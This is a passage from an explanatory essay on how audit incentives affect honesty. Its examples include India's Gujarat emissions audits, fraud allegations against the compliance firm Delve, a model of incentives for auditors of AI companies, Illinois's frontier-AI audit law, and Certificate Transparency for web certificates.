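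Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that central payment alone would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor, and that repeat measurements alone would still let plants choose lenient auditors. Some false reporting remained under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

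A security regulator or a group of large customers could copy much of this by assigning auditors, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. If the second team repeats one test in five, an auditor who invents ten results has only an 11% chance that none of them is checked.

A second team can recheck an auditor's work only on tests that have a clear answer, such as whether a company has encrypted its laptops or whether a former employee's account still works. Two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a network would withstand a foreign intelligence service. A company can also fix a setting before the second team arrives, so the team would need the original logs to know what the first auditor saw. Security audits also differ from audits of factory emissions because an attacker will look for whatever the audit leaves out.

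Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's water or electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had done so at least once to about one in ten of the plants. A customer who receives a bad security report can usually only buy from someone else. More accurate audits would probably change suppliers' behaviour less where bad results have such mild consequences.

### The allegations against Delve

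Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software to help companies prepare for security audits. It reached a valuation of $300 million. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published by an anonymous former client on 19 March 2026, alleges that the company gave clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and passed the reports to firms that signed them without checking.

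DeepDelver also says that clients could publish a page listing security measures before doing any work. The client's own page claimed a penetration test that nobody had carried out, in which hired experts would try to break into a system. In one sales negotiation, the price reportedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included. DeepDelver admits that the client adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it did not have time to rewrite them. If this account is true, the certificate cost so little that insecure firms could get it as easily as secure ones.

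Delve denies faking evidence. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that the pre-written documents are only templates for clients to edit, and that standard frameworks produce similar reports. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, later conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standards. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping any automation that touched auditors' work and offering customers free repeat audits. He also alleged that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign.

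Both sides agree that confidential audit records leaked and that Delve supplied pre-written documents, but they disagree about whether the auditors did independent tests. The concessions suggest that something was wrong with the process, but they do not prove fraud. A data theft would not make the leaked reports false, either.

Delve itself says that clients receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test their controls. This could be harmless, because a SOC 2 report includes the client's own description of its systems, but not if the draft also contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges. Delve also offers clients a network of auditors to choose from. An auditor that depends on such a network for most of its work has reason to please the company that runs it, as well as the client.

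The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. Honest clients also suffered, because they could no longer prove the security they had paid for. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) says that the company's security controls exist, but that it is in doubt whether anyone properly verified them.

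TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reports that LiteLLM, the AI software that attackers infected in March 2026 through the Trivy scanner, had also used Delve for its security certifications. There is no evidence that Delve's work caused the breach, although the attack became public only days after the accusations against Delve. SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on outside software, so a good auditor might have asked why a scanner could reach LiteLLM's publishing keys. Even a good auditor might have missed this, because these audits check a sample of controls and do not search for every weakness.

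In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* reports that the company has since completed the SOC 2 part. The company also rebuilt its release system after the attack, which probably did more for its users' security than the new report.

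### Paying auditors who find nothing

Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each violation they find could backfire when they audit AI companies. In their model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools, which reduce its payoff by 1 point. Without them, it detects nothing. AI companies then see how good the auditor is and decide whether to develop their systems safely.

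Consider the case where companies behave safely only if the auditor is good. An auditor who is paid only for catches will then find nothing to catch after buying the tools, and will lose the point it spent. So it doesn't buy them, and the companies take risks. Bova et al. instead recommend paying every auditor a fixed amount and taking the payment back if the government later finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. They call this a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, the auditor's results are:

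| Payment rule | Auditor buys good tools; companies act safely | Auditor doesn't buy them; companies take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only for catches | −1 | 0 |
| Paid unless it misses something | 0.2 | 0 |

In general, the payment has to exceed

extra cost of good auditing / (1 − *p*²),

where *p* is the poor auditor's chance of detecting an unsafe company. If *p* is zero, the payment only has to cover the extra cost. If *p* is 0.5, it has to be a third higher.

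In the inspection game, by contrast, a larger reward for a catch reduced violations because the operator could not see whether the inspector would look. If companies know how good the auditor is before they act, a good auditor deters violations it would have been paid to catch.

Bova et al. also simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied whichever of their peers were doing best. Paying auditors for catches had almost no effect on safety. Vigilant incentives led many, but not all, auditors to invest, because auditors tended to grow complacent once companies had behaved well for a while. The benefit was smaller when there were only about ten AI companies. The incentives could also slow companies whose work posed little risk.

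The model depends on the government discovering what the auditor missed. Suppose it discovers only a fraction *m* of the misses. A poor auditor then keeps the payment *g* with probability 1 − *m*, and buying good tools pays only if *gm* is greater than 1. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times the cost of the tools. The government could keep the payment at 1.2 by adding a fine of more than 8.8 for each miss it discovers. Theft of model weights may stay secret for years, so waiting for incidents could be a poor way to judge auditors. Gujarat's repeat measurements are better because they test the auditor's work within weeks, whether or not there has been an incident.

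### Illinois's audits from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. The audits start in 2028.

When the law requires every large developer to have an audit, having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Only the findings can do that, so it matters who sees them and how much detail they contain. If customers and regulators learn only that an audit took place, the audit is as weak a signal as the $6,000 certificate.

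The word "independent" should also be interpreted strictly. Gujarat's auditors were separate firms that could lose their licences, but they still misreported emissions because the plants chose and paid them. The pressure could be greater in frontier AI because auditors have few potential clients. An auditor with five clients that pay equally would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Illinois could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from developers. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because few organisations can test a frontier model or the security of its weights. Many of those also do other work for the developers.

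Repeat checks may be the most practical part to copy. A second team could use the preserved logs to rerun a fifth of the first auditor's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results but would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests. The second team would also need access to the developer's secrets, so the state would have to weigh better audits against the added risk of a leak.

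Unannounced checks between the annual audits would help too, as would penalties that a developer cannot avoid by merely promising improvements.

### How web certificates became publicly checkable

The certificate authorities that websites pay to vouch for their encryption keys once had much the same incentives as TRUSTe. Before the 2010s, browsers treated certificates from careful and careless authorities alike. Any authority a browser trusted could issue a certificate for any website, so a bank's security depended partly on companies it had never dealt with.

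In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's websites, to intercept the traffic of users in Iran, and investigators counted about 300,000 internet addresses exposed to it. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. In late August, an Iranian user reported a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google really used. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

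DigiNotar had passed its regular audits. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT later found outdated software on its public web servers and no antivirus software on the servers they examined.

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, published as a technical standard in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within a day. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome began requiring them for all newly issued certificates in 2018, and Apple did the same later that year. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it has to publish the certificate for these browsers to accept it.

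Each log can only grow. Its operator combines the certificates' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

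Website owners search the logs for certificates they did not request, or use a service that alerts them. Free riding is much less of a problem here than in code review, because each owner has a strong reason to look for its own name and can recognise a false certificate immediately. Researchers also search the logs for wider patterns. The log operators need checking too, since a dishonest one could show different versions of its log to different people. Outside monitors compare the versions they receive, and Chrome requires promises from more than one log to include the certificate.

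In September 2015, Google found in the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec was one of the largest authorities and accounted for roughly 30% of valid certificates. It said employees had created them for tests and first reported 23 such certificates. Google soon found more in the logs. Symantec then searched more widely and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, well before other authorities had to.

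In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper certificates in the logs. These certificates led investigators to partner companies that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates under its name. Google concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were unreliable because the partners had not followed the rules. Symantec replied that only 127 had been wrongly issued and that they had harmed nobody. Google was counting certificates that nobody could vouch for, whether or not they were known to be false.

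Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert in 2017. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, which gave websites time to replace them. The browser makers imposed this penalty based on evidence from the logs. They could do so because certificate authorities did not pay them for approval and could not sell certificates that browsers rejected.

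A similar log could list every security audit, with the auditor, the dates, the tests performed and whether the client ended the audit early. Clients could no longer hide failed attempts. Copied reports would also be easier to notice, because a customer normally sees one supplier's report at a time, in confidence. DeepDelver based its claim that Delve's clients received nearly identical reports on hundreds of leaked documents.

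The logs would do less for audits than they do for web certificates. Google can spot a false certificate in a log because it knows which ones it requested, but a supplier's customers don't know whether the supplier tested its backups. Someone would still have to repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.
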